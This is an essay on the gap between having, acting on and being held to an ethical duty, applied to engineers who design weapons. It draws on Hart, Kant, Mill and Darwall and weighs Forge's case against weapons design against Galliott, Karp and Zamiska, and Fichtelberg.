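# The gap between having an ethical duty and acting on it: engineers, scientists and weapons work

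## Having a duty, acting on it and being held to it

The ethics of weapons work concerns what engineers, scientists and other technical people may, must or must not do when what they make is used for war. Weapons work covers designing, improving, making or supplying weapons, or parts built for them. Weapons research is the part of this work that produces new or improved designs. Many other people work on dual-use technology, such as satellite navigation or software that recognises objects in pictures, which has both civilian and military uses. Some of them never learn that an army uses what they made.

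People disagree about the ethics of weapons work. Pacifists hold that nobody should make weapons. Many others think the work is permissible, at least for a state that defends itself, and some think that people with the right skills owe it to their country. Whichever view is right, people often don't do what they ought to do, even by their own standards. A missile engineer may have concluded years ago that the missile should not exist and still work on it. A software developer may believe that her country badly needs better air defences and that she ought to help build them, but stay in advertising because the pay is better.

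This gap is easy to miss because everyday talk does not distinguish between having a duty, acting on it and having it enforced by others. "Nobody has to turn down a defence contract" might mean that there is no duty to turn it down, that hardly anybody does, or that nobody will punish those who sign. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A duty, or obligation, is what morality requires of a person, whether or not the person does it or anyone makes them. Enforcement is any external penalty for breaching a duty, such as punishment, dismissal, expulsion or public blame.

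In an invented case, an engineer works for a small company that sells farmers and crop insurers software for analysing aerial photographs of farmland. She wrote most of the code that picks out small objects against a cluttered background. A defence contractor then licenses the software and adapts it to find vehicles and people in drone footage, so that an army can choose targets. The contractor wants better results on small moving objects, and her manager gives her the job. Nobody has broken a law. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that she ought to turn the job down, though whether she ought to is a hard question and some people would say that she should take it and do it well. If she takes the job, she still had the duty to refuse, even if the whole office congratulates her.

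### Pressure and obligation

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a robbery to distinguish duty from pressure. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), a gunman orders a man to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him. If the man obeys, people will say that he "was obliged" to hand over the money, but not that he "had an obligation" to.

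Being obliged, in this sense, is mostly a matter of psychology. The victim believed that refusing would bring serious harm, and he handed over his money to avoid it. Hart added that the threatened harm must not be trivial compared with the harm that complying would do to the victim or anyone else, so a man who gives up his wallet because a robber threatens to pinch him was not obliged to do so. There should perhaps also be reasonable grounds for thinking that the robber might carry out the threat. Saying that someone was obliged to do something also normally implies that he did it.

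None of this is necessary for having an obligation. A man with a duty to report for military service has that duty even if he believes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody will ever catch him, and whether or not he turns up. Hart's other example is a hardened swindler who had an obligation to pay his rent, even though he made off without paying and felt no pressure to pay.

An engineer who explains her work on a military project by saying "I had to, they would have fired me" is making the same kind of claim as someone who obeys a gunman. She may well be right about the pressure she was under, but that leaves open what her duty was. The condition about trivial harms also applies here. If the work would help to kill people who have done nothing to deserve it, losing a bonus looks as trivial as the pinch. It is harder to judge whether losing a job is also trivial by comparison.

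Hart argued against the theory, which he found in the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, among others, that having an obligation means being likely to suffer punishment or some other "evil" for disobeying. The theory is appealing because it replaces something mysterious-sounding with a probability. Hart objected that breaking a rule is a reason for punishment, which a forecast of punishment leaves out. His simpler objection was that if "duty" meant "likely punishment", it would be a contradiction to say that a man had a duty to report for service but ran no risk of punishment because he had left the country or bribed the court. People say such things without contradicting themselves.

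Hart still linked duty to social pressure. He held that a society treats a rule as imposing obligations, rather than as etiquette, when it insistently demands conformity and puts great pressure on those who deviate. That pressure can be informal, such as disapproval or feelings of shame and guilt. He also granted that there would be little point in talking about particular people's legal duties unless sanctions generally followed offences. So a rule needs pressure behind it to impose duties, but one person's duty under the rule does not depend on that person's chances of getting caught.

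Kenneth Einar Himma, who develops Hart's account, ties having a duty more closely to being held to it in the case of law. He argues that social pressure, in the form of the state's authorisation to use coercion against those who do not comply, constitutes a citizen's legal obligation. On this account, a draft evader who escapes punishment because the police never find him still has a legal duty, since the state has authorised them to coerce him.

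Hart's account describes the obligations that a group recognises, and a group can fail to recognise something that morality requires. Slave-owning societies, for example, put very little pressure on slave-owners to free anyone. In many places there is no insistent social demand that engineers avoid work on targeting software, and the pressure may run the other way. The crop-survey engineer's society may therefore have no rule that requires her to refuse, but she could still have a moral duty to do so.

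### Duties that others may enforce

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Immanuel Kant held that others have the right to compel a person to perform duties of justice, while duties of virtue rest on "free self-constraint only". He reasoned that duties of virtue are duties to have certain ends, and nobody can force an end on someone else. A state that makes a rich man pay for a hospital cannot force him to care about the patients. The Kant scholar Wood (2009) puts the contrast more strongly, saying that others must not enforce ethical duties from outside at all, because doing so violates the rights of the person they coerce.

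According to *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2025), a chapter on Kant's philosophy of law, Kant classes keeping a promise as a duty of right, which others may enforce, but keeping it where no coercion is possible is still "a proof of virtue". The chapter also gives the example of a state's highest rulers. Their duty to rule justly is no weaker because nobody above them can coerce them, but only their own respect for the moral law can make them fulfil it.

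Kant also thought that only beings who can fail to do their duty have duties. He saw duty as a constraint, which makes sense only for beings whom pleasure can tempt to break a law even though they accept its authority. "Ought" does not apply to a holy being, because it would do the right thing anyway.

The crop-survey engineer has both kinds of duty that Kant distinguished. Her employment contract gives her a duty to do the work she agreed to do, and the company may hold her to it, within limits. If she has a duty to care what becomes of strangers, nobody can force her to care. A duty to refuse the targeting job is harder to classify. If taking it would make her a party to unjust killing, the people at risk could demand that she stop, and a state could rightly forbid the work, even if no state does. If the reason is only that she ought to put her talent to peaceful ends, it looks like a duty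 of virtue, and others would wrong her by forcing her to refuse.

### Whether duty depends on sanction

John Stuart Mill seems to deny that duty and enforcement can be separated in this way. In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he wrote that calling an act wrong implies that the person ought to be punished for it, if not by law then by the opinion of other people, and if not by opinion then by "the reproaches of his own conscience". He thought that others may exact a duty from a person as they would a debt.

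Mill's claim is about what *ought* to happen to the wrongdoer, so a duty can exist even when no one is punished for breaching it. He wrote that prudence, or other people's interests, may count against exacting a duty, though the person would have no right to complain if someone did exact it. He expected the law to leave many injustices alone, because people are rightly afraid of giving magistrates so much power over individuals. In those cases, he thought, people regard the wrongdoer's impunity as an evil and try to make up for it with disapproval. They could hardly do that if impunity meant that there had been no wrong.

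Sometimes the means of enforcing a duty would itself be wrong. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2011) points out that nobody should amputate thieves' hands, even if that would end theft, and that theft is still impermissible.

Mill's test separates a duty to refuse weapons work from a refusal that is merely admirable. He noted that we may admire people for doing something, and even dislike them for not doing it, without thinking them bound to do it. Suppose that the engineer resigns over the targeting job and her colleagues think well of her. Anyone who thinks the colleague who takes over the job deserves no blame, even from his own conscience, must think that resigning was admirable but optional, while anyone who thinks he does deserve blame thinks it was a duty. Likewise, those who regard defence work as a duty,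 and not just a worthy career, have to think that a gifted engineer who could help and won't deserves some blame.

Mill and Kant do disagree about public opinion. Mill was willing to let public disapproval enforce duties that the law should not. Wood counts "other social pressures", along with criminal and civil law, as forms of external coercion that nobody may use to enforce ethical duties. So for a Kantian, whether activists may shame an engineer into leaving a weapons laboratory depends on what sort of duty she is breaching. For Mill, it depends on whether she is doing wrong and whether shaming her would do more good than harm.

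Stephen Darwall has reworked Mill's idea in terms of accountability. In *Bipolar Obligation* (2013), he holds that an act is wrong if and only if a person who did it without an excuse would deserve blame. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, he treats blaming someone as making a demand of them, not just thinking badly of them. Making that demand assumes that the person can recognise it as legitimate and act on it.

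On Darwall's account, anyone has the standing, as a member of the moral community, to hold a person to a moral obligation, and that includes the person herself. Some obligations are also owed *to* someone in particular, who then has an authority that outsiders lack. A person who receives a promise can insist on it, release the promiser from it or forgive its breach, and a bystander cannot. The engineer's company can likewise release her from her contractual duties. If her software wrongs the people in the drone footage, they have a claim of their own against her. They will almost certainly never find out who she is, but nothing in Darwall's account makes their authority depend on their using it.

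Darwall also says that blaming someone does not create the moral demand. A sergeant who orders her troops to fall in gives them a reason they did not have before, whereas moral demands, he writes, do not come into existence through somebody making them in blame. He has since restated the view in *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, again in terms of what *would* be blameworthy in someone who lacked an excuse.

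One could fairly object that Mill and Darwall have the explanation backwards, and that people deserve blame for an act because it is wrong. But this dispute is about which "ought" comes first, and on either view a wrong that nobody punishes is still a wrong. Making duty depend on actual sanctions would mean replacing the "ought" with predictions about who will suffer what, and then the man who bribed the court would have had no duty.

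### What does count against a supposed duty

Even if a lack of enforcement does not cancel a duty, other things can, such as impossibility. Most philosophers accept some version of the principle that "ought implies can". *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) defends a strict version, in which people are obligated at any given time to do only what they have the ability and opportunity to do at that time. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley, 2024) takes a standard illustration from the philosopher David Copp. A man is drowning while a woman, Aurelia, looks on, and sharks would stop her from reaching him. It seems to follow that she has no duty to rescue him.

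The crop-survey engineer cannot stop the army's bombing on her own, so she can reasonably deny that she has a duty to prevent it. But her inability to stop the strikes is no defense against a duty not to write the code, because she can refuse to write it.

"I can't" is also easy to confuse with "I won't". Estlund grants that inability blocks a requirement but argues that unwillingness does not, even if everyone is certain to be unwilling. His test is that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. By that test, a man who cannot stand to sit in a business meeting with a woman is still able to do so, and the rule against excluding women still applies to him. An engineer who says she could never bring herself to leave a project she loves may be describing her character accurately, but she is still able to leave. Estlund adds that if people never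 meet a standard, that may count against the people rather than the standard, and the same may be true when few engineers ever refuse anything.

*An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) offers experimental evidence against the principle. Bradley discusses a student who promised to hand in a paper by nine in the morning but went to the cinema instead of writing it. At 8:57 the student says he has no obligation to hand it in because he no longer can. Few people would excuse him. Bradley proposes that the meaning of "ought" depends on the conversation. It implies "can" when people are deciding what to do next, but not when they are describing an ideal. When they are assigning blame, it implies "can" unless the person is to blame for being unable.

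That last condition could apply to some people in technical work. Suppose the engineer had for years deliberately avoided finding out who the customers were, and then learned that an army had been using her code. It is too late for her to refuse to write it, but she chose not to know while she could still have refused, so she gets no more sympathy than the student.

The dispute about the principle probably matters less for weapons work than it might seem, because an engineer can nearly always decline a task unless she is doing forced labour. Declining usually requires some sacrifice, but whether a very large sacrifice cancels a duty or only makes breaching it more forgivable is a separate question.

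A supposed duty can also fail because it rested on a convention that nobody follows any more. Hart analysed a social rule as regular conduct together with a shared attitude that treats the conduct as a standard. When both have gone, no rule is left. Suppose the engineer's company used to hold a staff vote before taking on a military customer, but has since taken on three without a vote, and nobody minded. She has no duty to call a vote just because people used to. If colleagues still grumbled each time management skipped the vote, the rule would survive despite being broken, because they would still be treating it as a standard.

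How much this matters depends on what the duty is based on. Darwall notes that duties of custom and etiquette can exist without giving anyone a real reason to comply. He also describes rule consequentialists, who judge rules by the good they do. In their view, a convention binds people only because it is socially useful, and a lapsed convention may be useless. A duty not to help kill innocent people was never a convention, so it cannot lapse through disuse.

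### Justification and excuse

A person who appears to have breached a duty can offer a justification or an excuse. Someone who offers a justification claims that the act was not wrong, while someone who offers an excuse concedes that it was wrong but denies being fully to blame. Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that both clear a person, unlike diplomatic immunity, and that people have found it hard to agree on exactly how justifications and excuses differ. A diplomat who drives drunk and cannot be prosecuted because of immunity has neither.

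Suppose the crop-survey engineer takes the targeting job. If the army is defending its country against an invasion, and her improvements lead it to hit tanks instead of houses, she may be justified. If so, she has nothing to apologise for, can carry on, and might reasonably encourage others to join her. Now suppose the war is unjust and her manager told her the moving objects were cattle. She has contributed to something wrong, but the lie excuses her. It stops excusing her once she finds out, and it doesn't excuse a colleague who knew all along.

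Many familiar defences could be either justifications or excuses. An engineer who says "I had a family to support" might mean that her duty to her children outweighed her duty to refuse, or that she did wrong under pressure that most people would have given in to. The justification needs an argument about how much her children's needs weigh against the harm. The excuse needs only the truth about her circumstances, but she has to admit that she did wrong.

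Philosophers do not always keep these terms distinct. As Bradley presents it, the argument from Aurelia and the sharks concludes that she has no duty because she has an excuse. By the definitions used here that is a mistake, since someone with no duty has done nothing that needs excusing. Darwall's formula depends on the distinction, because it allows an act to be wrong even when nobody should blame the person who did it, provided that they would deserve blame without the excuse.

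### Where a duty can fail to become an act

Assume again that the crop-survey engineer really does have a duty to refuse. There are several places where it can come to nothing.

- She may not see it. She has never thought about who gets hurt, or she has thought about it and come to the wrong conclusion.
- She may accept the duty in general and not apply it to her own job. She would agree at once that nobody should help an army to attack civilians, but what she does all day is improve the detection of small objects, and that seems to her a different subject.
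- She may see that it applies to her and not be moved, although philosophers dispute whether a sincere moral belief can leave a person cold.
- She may want to refuse and find the cost too high. Her visa depends on the job, say, or she would be letting down a team she likes.
- She may refuse, and the software may ship on time anyway.

Much the same list would apply to someone with the opposite duty. An engineer who ought to help with her country's air defences can also overlook that duty, suppose it applies to other people, or be put off by the pay.

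Enforcement affects some of these points and has little effect on others. A professional body that disciplines its members can change how the consequences of refusing compare with those of going along, and that may be enough for the engineer who is afraid for her job. It will do little for the one who thinks the rule covers bombs and not her work on pictures of fields. The points also differ in how far they excuse her. Ignorance can excuse her if she did not bring it on herself, and severe hardship may excuse her at least in part. Simply not being moved by a duty is rarely an excuse, as with Hart's swindler, who felt no pressure to pay his rent.

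The engineer whose refusal had no effect differs from the others because she did act. Whether she did her duty depends on what the duty was. She did it if she only had to keep her own work out of the killing, whatever the company ships. If she had to keep the software away from the army, she failed, though she may never have been able to succeed.

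## Arguments for and against a duty not to design weapons

The crop-survey engineer's duty to refuse has so far been only an assumption. People disagree about whether engineers ever have such a duty. John Forge, a philosopher at Sydney University, makes the most sweeping argument that they do. He thinks nobody should design weapons for any country, however good its cause, and says himself that this is at one end of the range of possible positions. Others hold that a state may defend itself, so engineers may design its weapons. Some say that engineers who could do this well ought to.

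### Forge's argument

Forge summarised his reasoning in an exchange with Jai Galliott, who works on defence ethics at the University of New South Wales. It appeared as *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), but Forge's conclusion covers every kind of weapon. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to harm people without a justification.
2. Only the prevention of harm can justify harming. The person who does it must have good reason to believe that it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes.
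3. The same is true of providing the means to harm.
4. Designing a weapon provides a new means to harm, and others can build from the design for decades, in places and for purposes that the designer cannot foresee.
5. So the designer never has good reason to believe that her design will prevent as much harm as it causes, and she acts wrongly in producing it.

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), Forge imagines a researcher, J, who does experiments and calculations in her laboratory and hurts nobody. An obvious reply to the third premise is that J could agree it is wrong to harm people without justification but say that this has nothing to do with her. Forge grants that the rule does not apply to J directly, so he adds the "means principle", under which nobody may knowingly equip others to do unjustified harm. J cannot plead ignorance, because she works in a weapons laboratory and knows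 what weapons are for.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Weapons researchers produce knowledge, in the form of plans and know-how, which does not wear out. The AK-47 rifles that the North Vietnamese army carried have presumably rusted away, but Soviet soldiers in Afghanistan and people who killed civilians in Iraq also used rifles of that design. Hobbyists still build the onager, a one-armed catapult that soldiers used at the siege of Syracuse in 212 BCE. Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47, said in old age that it distressed him to see the rifle kill peaceful people, and that he calmed himself by remembering that he had invented it to protect his country.

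Forge's other main example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. By 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had worked out how to build its bombs, and it was clear that Germany had none. Szilard and several colleagues then proposed in the Franck Report that the United States demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island. The government ignored them and dropped two bombs on Japanese cities. Nobody could take back the design once Szilard's reason for starting the work no longer applied.

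Forge does not condemn everyone who makes weapons. Soviet factories built T-34 tanks during the Second World War to fight the German invasion, and he thinks that building them was clearly justified. But the Soviet Union later used the same type of tank against the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. A factory manager in 1943 knew which war her tanks were for, while the designers could not have foreseen the tank's use in Hungary. Forge overstates this contrast, since a tank built in 1945 could still have been running in 1953. Still, existing tanks wear out and run short of parts, whereas a design can be used to build new ones indefinitely.

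The argument does not assume pacifism, as the tank factories show. Forge thinks the Soviet Union had good reason to fight Germany, and none of his premises forbids a country to defend itself. A country that followed his advice could have an army and, in a war it was right to fight, could build more of the weapons it already knew how to build, but it could not invent better ones.

Forge's position has hardened. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he allowed exceptions if there was strong assurance that the weapon would serve only just ends and by just means. Three years later, he suggested that scientists should work on weapons only when their country faced an immediate threat of aggression. They should form a collective, keep the patent, license it to the state's arms makers until the threat had passed, and ensure that any leftover weapons were destroyed. He admitted that this might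 be utopian. By the 2021 exchange, he allowed no exceptions. He seems to have kept his basic principle but given up hope that any designer could get the assurance he had asked for.

### What weapons are for

Many products end up hurting people, so Forge has to explain why weapons designers are a special case. He distinguishes three kinds of purpose that an artefact (any made object) can have. The primary purpose is what it is designed to do, which for an assault rifle is to kill or injure people. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one. For example, pointing a rifle at an attacker may end an attack without a shot, but only because the rifle can kill. A secondary purpose is unrelated to the primary one, as when a soldier puts a flower in the barrel to cheer up the barrack room.

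Forge argues that designers are always responsible for an artefact's primary purpose, and that weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill. If a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, that is a secondary use, and in his view the truck's designer is not responsible. Forge needed this distinction to answer an objection from David Resnik, who reviewed one of his books, and later from Galliott. They objected that cars also kill people in ways their designers cannot foresee, so Forge's reasoning seemed to condemn car designers too. Galliott added that governments regulate cars and drivers strictly but don't prohibit new designs.

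Forge's reply deals with the car example, but it changes what his argument rests on. A car designer can be practically certain that people will die in accidents with her car, while someone who designs a rifle for a peaceful country may reasonably hope that nobody will ever fire it at a person. So if the rifle designer does wrong and the car designer doesn't, the reason must be partly that the rifle is meant for killing, and not just the risk of unforeseen harm. Galliott denies this, writing that an intention to kill is of "little moral relevance in the grand picture", which is hard to believe. Most people see a difference between making something that sometimes kills and making something so that it can kill. That difference means the weapons designer has to justify something the car designer doesn't, but it leaves open whether she can.

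Forge uses the same distinction to answer a designer who says that she builds deterrents. Deterrence, he argues, is a derivative purpose and depends on circumstances that change. NATO's cruise missiles helped deter the armies of the Warsaw Pact, but when that threat disappeared, the United States rearmed its missiles and used them in the Gulf Wars. Forge also denies that any weapon is defensive by nature. A country that strikes first could use missile interceptors to stop the retaliation, and he writes that, by all accounts, the Soviet Union saw Ronald Reagan's missile-defence plans in that light. Nor does he think that precision makes a weapon acceptable in itself, because the guided bomb that lets one attacker hit a bridge and spare the hospital beside it also helps another attacker hit the hospital.

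Forge is right that no design guarantees good use, but a designer often knows things that affect how much harm a weapon is likely to do. The designer of a guided bomb may know which army will get it, whether that army has tried to spare hospitals in the past, and how tightly the government controls exports, even though none of this is certain.

Forge is less clear about how much of the later killing a designer is responsible for. Early in the debate with Galliott, he says that Paul Mauser, who designed the German army's rifle in 1898, is not responsible for the murder of at least a million people in the Soviet Union by killing squads who carried it. He says a designer is responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to believe that her weapon would be used in that conflict. Yet in his last reply he says that Kalashnikov, who could not have foreseen the events of 1953 in East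 Germany, is among those responsible for the use of his rifle there. These views are hard to reconcile. Forge's main conclusion still holds, because he thinks the wrong lies in providing the means to kill, which a designer has done before anyone fires a shot. But Galliott's complaint that the account lacks shades of grey seems partly fair. Forge replies that blame comes in degrees but responsibility does not.

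### The case for helping to defend a country

The simplest argument against a duty not to design weapons is that if people may defend themselves against an invader, they may also equip themselves to do it, and somebody has to design the equipment. Deterrence makes the argument stronger, because a weapon that prevents an invasion prevents more harm than one that helps to drive the invader out. Forge accepts that defence and deterrence could in principle justify supplying weapons, but denies that they can justify designing new ones.

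Others argue from the state's duty to protect its citizens. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, an article about artificial intelligence, cyber operations and the enhancement of soldiers' bodies, bases this duty on the social contract. A state that develops these technologies risks causing unjust harm, but a state that doesn't develop them exposes its citizens to adversaries with fewer scruples, which the article also treats as a moral failure. The article still concludes that an adversary's bad conduct does not license the same conduct in return, and that a state may examine a technology and decide that the moral objections are too strong.

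Galliott applies this reasoning about states to the people who design weapons. He agrees with Forge that designers are responsible for the uses they intend or could reasonably foresee, and even for a weapon that goes out of control, since they know this can happen. But he thinks this responsibility is a reason to take part. He borrows the philosopher James Garvey's idea that "ought implies can" sometimes holds in reverse, so that "can implies ought", because people whose money or political power helped to cause a problem ought to help fix it. Galliott extends this to weapons designers, arguing that the more intellectual or economic resources people have, the stronger their obligation to take reasonable action. He does not think withdrawing is reasonable in a world where states settle their hardest disputes by force. He also worries that less reputable manufacturers would take over if designers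 withdrew.

Galliott believes that good engineers could make weapons less harmful. A missile's seeker might recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort the strike. Autonomous weapons might carry the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites, and a gun might fire at a person only if its authorised user was holding it. He also argues that bans can backfire. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars soldiers from using tear gas in warfare, so they may have to shoot people they could otherwise have driven off. Some governments that stay out of humanitarian crises for fear of casualties might step in if they could send machines.

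Galliott's examples are mostly things that engineers could do, and Galliott offers little evidence that armies would buy them or keep them switched on. Forge's point about the hospital also applies here, because a weapon that has the locations of hospitals can be set to target them. But the examples do count against a complete ban, which would stop engineers from adding safeguards as well as bigger warheads.

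Other defenders of weapons work appeal to citizenship. The philosopher Kenneth Kemp has defended scientific research for the military as a civic duty, which would make it similar to paying taxes or serving on a jury. A citizen who enjoys an army's protection but will do nothing to support it looks like a free rider.

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska base engineers' duty to help defend their country on gratitude as well as need. Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. According to Palantir's summary of the book, *The Technological Republic, in brief* (2026), Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the country that made its rise possible, and its engineers have an "affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". According to Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy*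 (2025), Karp and Zamiska think that software will decide this century's conflicts, and that the United States will lose its power unless its best engineers work with the government again, above all with the military. UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) reports that most technology firms seem reluctant to do so, while China and Russia recruit their brightest minds for national projects.

### What a designer cannot know

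Forge's second premise requires the designer to have good reason to believe that her weapon will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. But in the exchange with Galliott, he applies a much harder test when he says that she cannot have good reason to believe that the weapon will have *only* justified uses. Robert Watson-Watt, whom Forge counts among the well-meaning weapons researchers, developed the radar that helped Britain to hold off German bombers in 1940. Air forces have since used radar to guide bombing raids, some of them surely unjustified, but it doesn't follow that radar has done more harm than it prevented.

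Forge can use the weaker test and argue that a designer cannot know the overall balance either, because the harm continues for decades. That is often true, but his test requires only good reason to believe, not knowledge. A scientist whose country is about to be overrun has strong evidence of a great and imminent harm, and must weigh it against harms that may come later, through people she can't identify, in wars that may not happen. She could reasonably conclude that the imminent harm is greater. If nobody could ever judge distant effects this way, it would be hard to justify many other decisions, including some of the decisions to fight that Forge accepts.

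In *The Real Costs of War*, Forge concedes that people can sometimes make good estimates of what a war will cost and achieve. He thinks these are short wars in which a coalition has overwhelming force, so designing new weapons is unnecessary and would take too long anyway. The point about time is weaker for software than for tanks, since programmers can change a targeting system in days. The claim that new weapons are unnecessary is more plausible, but it concerns the winning side. A country that is losing may need new weapons badly, even though nobody can say how the war will end.

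The most doubtful premise is missing from the list above. In reply to Galliott, Forge says that on his view of morality a person who fails to prevent harm is not blameworthy. Without this premise, uncertainty would count against refusing as well as against designing. An engineer who accepts a job on air defences does not know where the design will end up, but one who turns it down does not know what will happen to the cities they would have protected. Forge can ignore the uncertainty about refusing only because he thinks that refusing needs no justification.

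Many people agree with Forge that causing harm is worse than letting it happen, but far fewer believe that letting it happen is never blameworthy. If there had been no sharks and Aurelia had let the man drown to keep her clothes dry, nearly everyone would blame her. The same should hold for an engineer who could protect a city with little sacrifice but chooses not to. Forge could reply that pulling a man out of the water puts nobody else in danger, while handing out a new weapon does. That is a strong reason not to design weapons unless the danger is clear and the likely users can be trusted. But this position allows exceptions, and it is close to the one Forge held in 2004.

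According to Leveringhaus, a political philosopher who has reviewed two of Forge's books, Forge holds that weapons research is neither permissible nor excusable. But Forge wrote in 2007 that nobody should judge Kalashnikov, Szilard or Watson-Watt harshly, because it took the atomic bomb to make everyone realise how far work done for one purpose could serve another. In his view, designers since then no longer have that excuse, and saying they only wanted their work to have good uses does not excuse them either.

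Leveringhaus contrasts Forge with Hegel, who thought that humanity needed gunpowder and therefore invented it. Forge rejects the assumption that a need for weapons settles whether to invent them. In his *Foreword* to the journal issue that carried Forge's debate with Galliott, Leveringhaus complains that philosophers have written a great deal about when soldiers may use force and far less about weapons, as if weapons were a mere technicality once the rules for fighting were in place. A reader who rejects Forge's conclusion could still accept that designing a weapon needs its own justification, separate from that for the war.

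### From a country's needs to an engineer's duty

The arguments for a duty to help are weakest where they move from what a country needs to what one engineer owes it. A country needs surgeons, but a student with steady hands has no resulting duty to become one, because the country can train and pay people who want the job. An engineer would owe her labour only if her skill were rare and too few others were willing, or if she had some special tie to the problem. Whether that is so depends on facts about the labour market, which can't be established by appealing to self-defence or the social contract.

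Galliott's "can implies ought" has the same difficulty, since talented people can do far more good things than anyone could require of them. Garvey's version is more plausible because it concerns people whose resources helped to cause the problem, but this description fits an established arms manufacturer better than someone who builds shopping websites. Even for the manufacturer, "reasonable action" might mean campaigning for a treaty or developing ways to detect forbidden weapons.

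Galliott also suggests that a designer may do wrong by refusing on his own to do what everyone else has sanctioned and requires of him. If the public does not support the war or the technology, he says, the politicians are responsible and the designer is not. This is hard to reconcile with his own view that designers must answer for foreseeable uses of what they make. Wars also rarely have unanimous support. An election gives a government authority to buy weapons, but not to decide which citizens will design them. Many states that conscript soldiers exempt conscientious objectors, and Galliott himself wants manufacturers to let their engineers refuse certain projects without fear of reprimand.

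It is unclear who owes the debt that Karp and Zamiska describe. The founder of a company that grew rich on publicly funded research might, but a programmer who arrived from abroad last year has received much less from the country. It is also unclear why meeting it should require work on weapons. According to UTS, Karp and Zamiska also call on firms to help with public health, education and law and order, so an engineer who spends her career on hospital records could say that she has met her obligation.

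An engineer can also owe a debt to a country that is in the wrong. Russian engineers owe Russia for their schooling just as Americans owe the United States, and if gratitude were enough, the Russians would have a duty to design missiles for the invasion of Ukraine. Most people drawn to the argument would want to reject that conclusion, so they have to add that the cause must be just. Much then depends on who decides whether it is. A reviewer of the book for Econlib asks whether a partnership between engineers and political leaders is the solution, and what role it would leave for everybody else.

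There may still be a duty to help. Suppose an invasion has begun, the army's air-defence software keeps failing, and only a few dozen people in the country understand it. One of them thinks the defence is just and could help without much sacrifice, but she stays at a games company because the work is more fun. If bystanders sometimes have a duty to rescue, she has a duty to help. But her duty comes from the emergency and her rare skill, so it would not bind every engineer in peacetime.

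### Choosing employers and weapons

A middle position between a general ban on weapons work and a general duty to do it is to separate acceptable work from unacceptable work. Aaron Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, does this with just war theory, a set of principles on when a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and how it may fight (*jus in bello*). He accepts that national defence requires weapons, but he thinks the ethics of war binds the civilians who make them. In his view, loyalty to an employer does not excuse an engineer, just as following orders has not excused soldiers since the Nuremberg trials. He says engineers have "second order responsibility", like that of an accessory to a crime.

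The principles about going to war mainly affect an engineer's choice of employer. She has no say in whether her country goes to war, but she can ask whether her company sells to aggressive governments or otherwise makes wars more likely. Fichtelberg compares her with an engineer who knowingly designs machinery for a cigarette factory. His extreme example is the German industrialist Gustav Krupp, a civilian whom the Allies indicted at Nuremberg along with Nazi leaders for his part in planning aggressive war. They dropped him from the trial because his mind was failing, not because he was a civilian.

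Fichtelberg also gives a reason to be careful with appeals to patriotism. Arms companies sell abroad, and they have lobbied hard for weapons, such as the Crusader howitzer, that many experts thought the United States no longer needed. So an engineer cannot assume her work defends the country just because the government pays for it. Anyone who relies on the civic argument has to look at the particular project.

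The principles about how to fight affect which weapons an engineer may design. Fichtelberg holds that some weapons are wrong by nature because nobody could use them without breaking those principles. They include inherently cruel, indiscriminate or unchivalrous weapons, and he counts biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among them. An engineer should never design these, though she may work on protection against them. The designer of an ordinary weapon is not responsible if someone turns it on civilians. "Morally mixed" weapons fall between these two groups because people can use them properly only in rare cases. Flamethrowers, for example, had an acceptable use against fortified gun positions in the Second World War. Landmines go on killing civilians for decades, but those in the closed zone between North and South Korea may endanger no passing civilians.

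The designer of a mixed weapon has to ask whether bad use is common enough to make her responsible. Fichtelberg rejects strict liability, under which she would answer for all the harm her product does. He takes a better comparison from Hart and Tony Honoré, in which people blame someone who neglects common precautions even when another person deliberately exploits the neglect. By this standard, Kalashnikov need not have foreseen every war, but someone who designs a cheap rifle for export to unstable states can hardly claim surprise when it is used in a massacre. This seems a fairer test than Forge's because it requires the designer to take care, but not to know the future.

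Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the argument that engineers have a duty not to design weapons. Those who believe in deterrence say that nuclear weapons exist so that nobody will use them, while Fichtelberg says that engineers make weapons to be used and cannot control what happens afterwards. He cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, which described the damage that nuclear weapons do across borders and generations, and he reads it as a judgement that they are intrinsically immoral. But the court did not reach a definite conclusion on whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. Saying that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate does not refute the view that deterrence has prevented a world war, but an engineer who holds that view has to explain how it can be right to threaten an attack that would be wrong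 to carry out.

Fichtelberg admits that he has no clear procedure for a working engineer to follow, and that many engineers work on one small part of a project whose purpose they may not know. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Military & Defense Research Subject Aid*, the philosopher Jesper Ryberg takes a similar view of scientists in military research. He is not convinced by arguments that they bear little or no responsibility for how others use their work, but he finds the connection complex.

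### Two ways to fall short

The missile engineer who thinks the missile should not exist but still works on it is failing by their own standards, and so is the developer who thinks she ought to help with air defences but stays in advertising. Whether either is failing in a real duty depends on who is right. If Forge is right, the missile engineer does wrong by continuing, and the developer has no duty to help, whatever she believes. If Karp and Zamiska are right, the developer owes her country work that she is not doing. On Fichtelberg's principles, the missile engineer would have to look at what the missile does and who buys it. Fichtelberg asserts no duty to take part, so the developer could stay in advertising.

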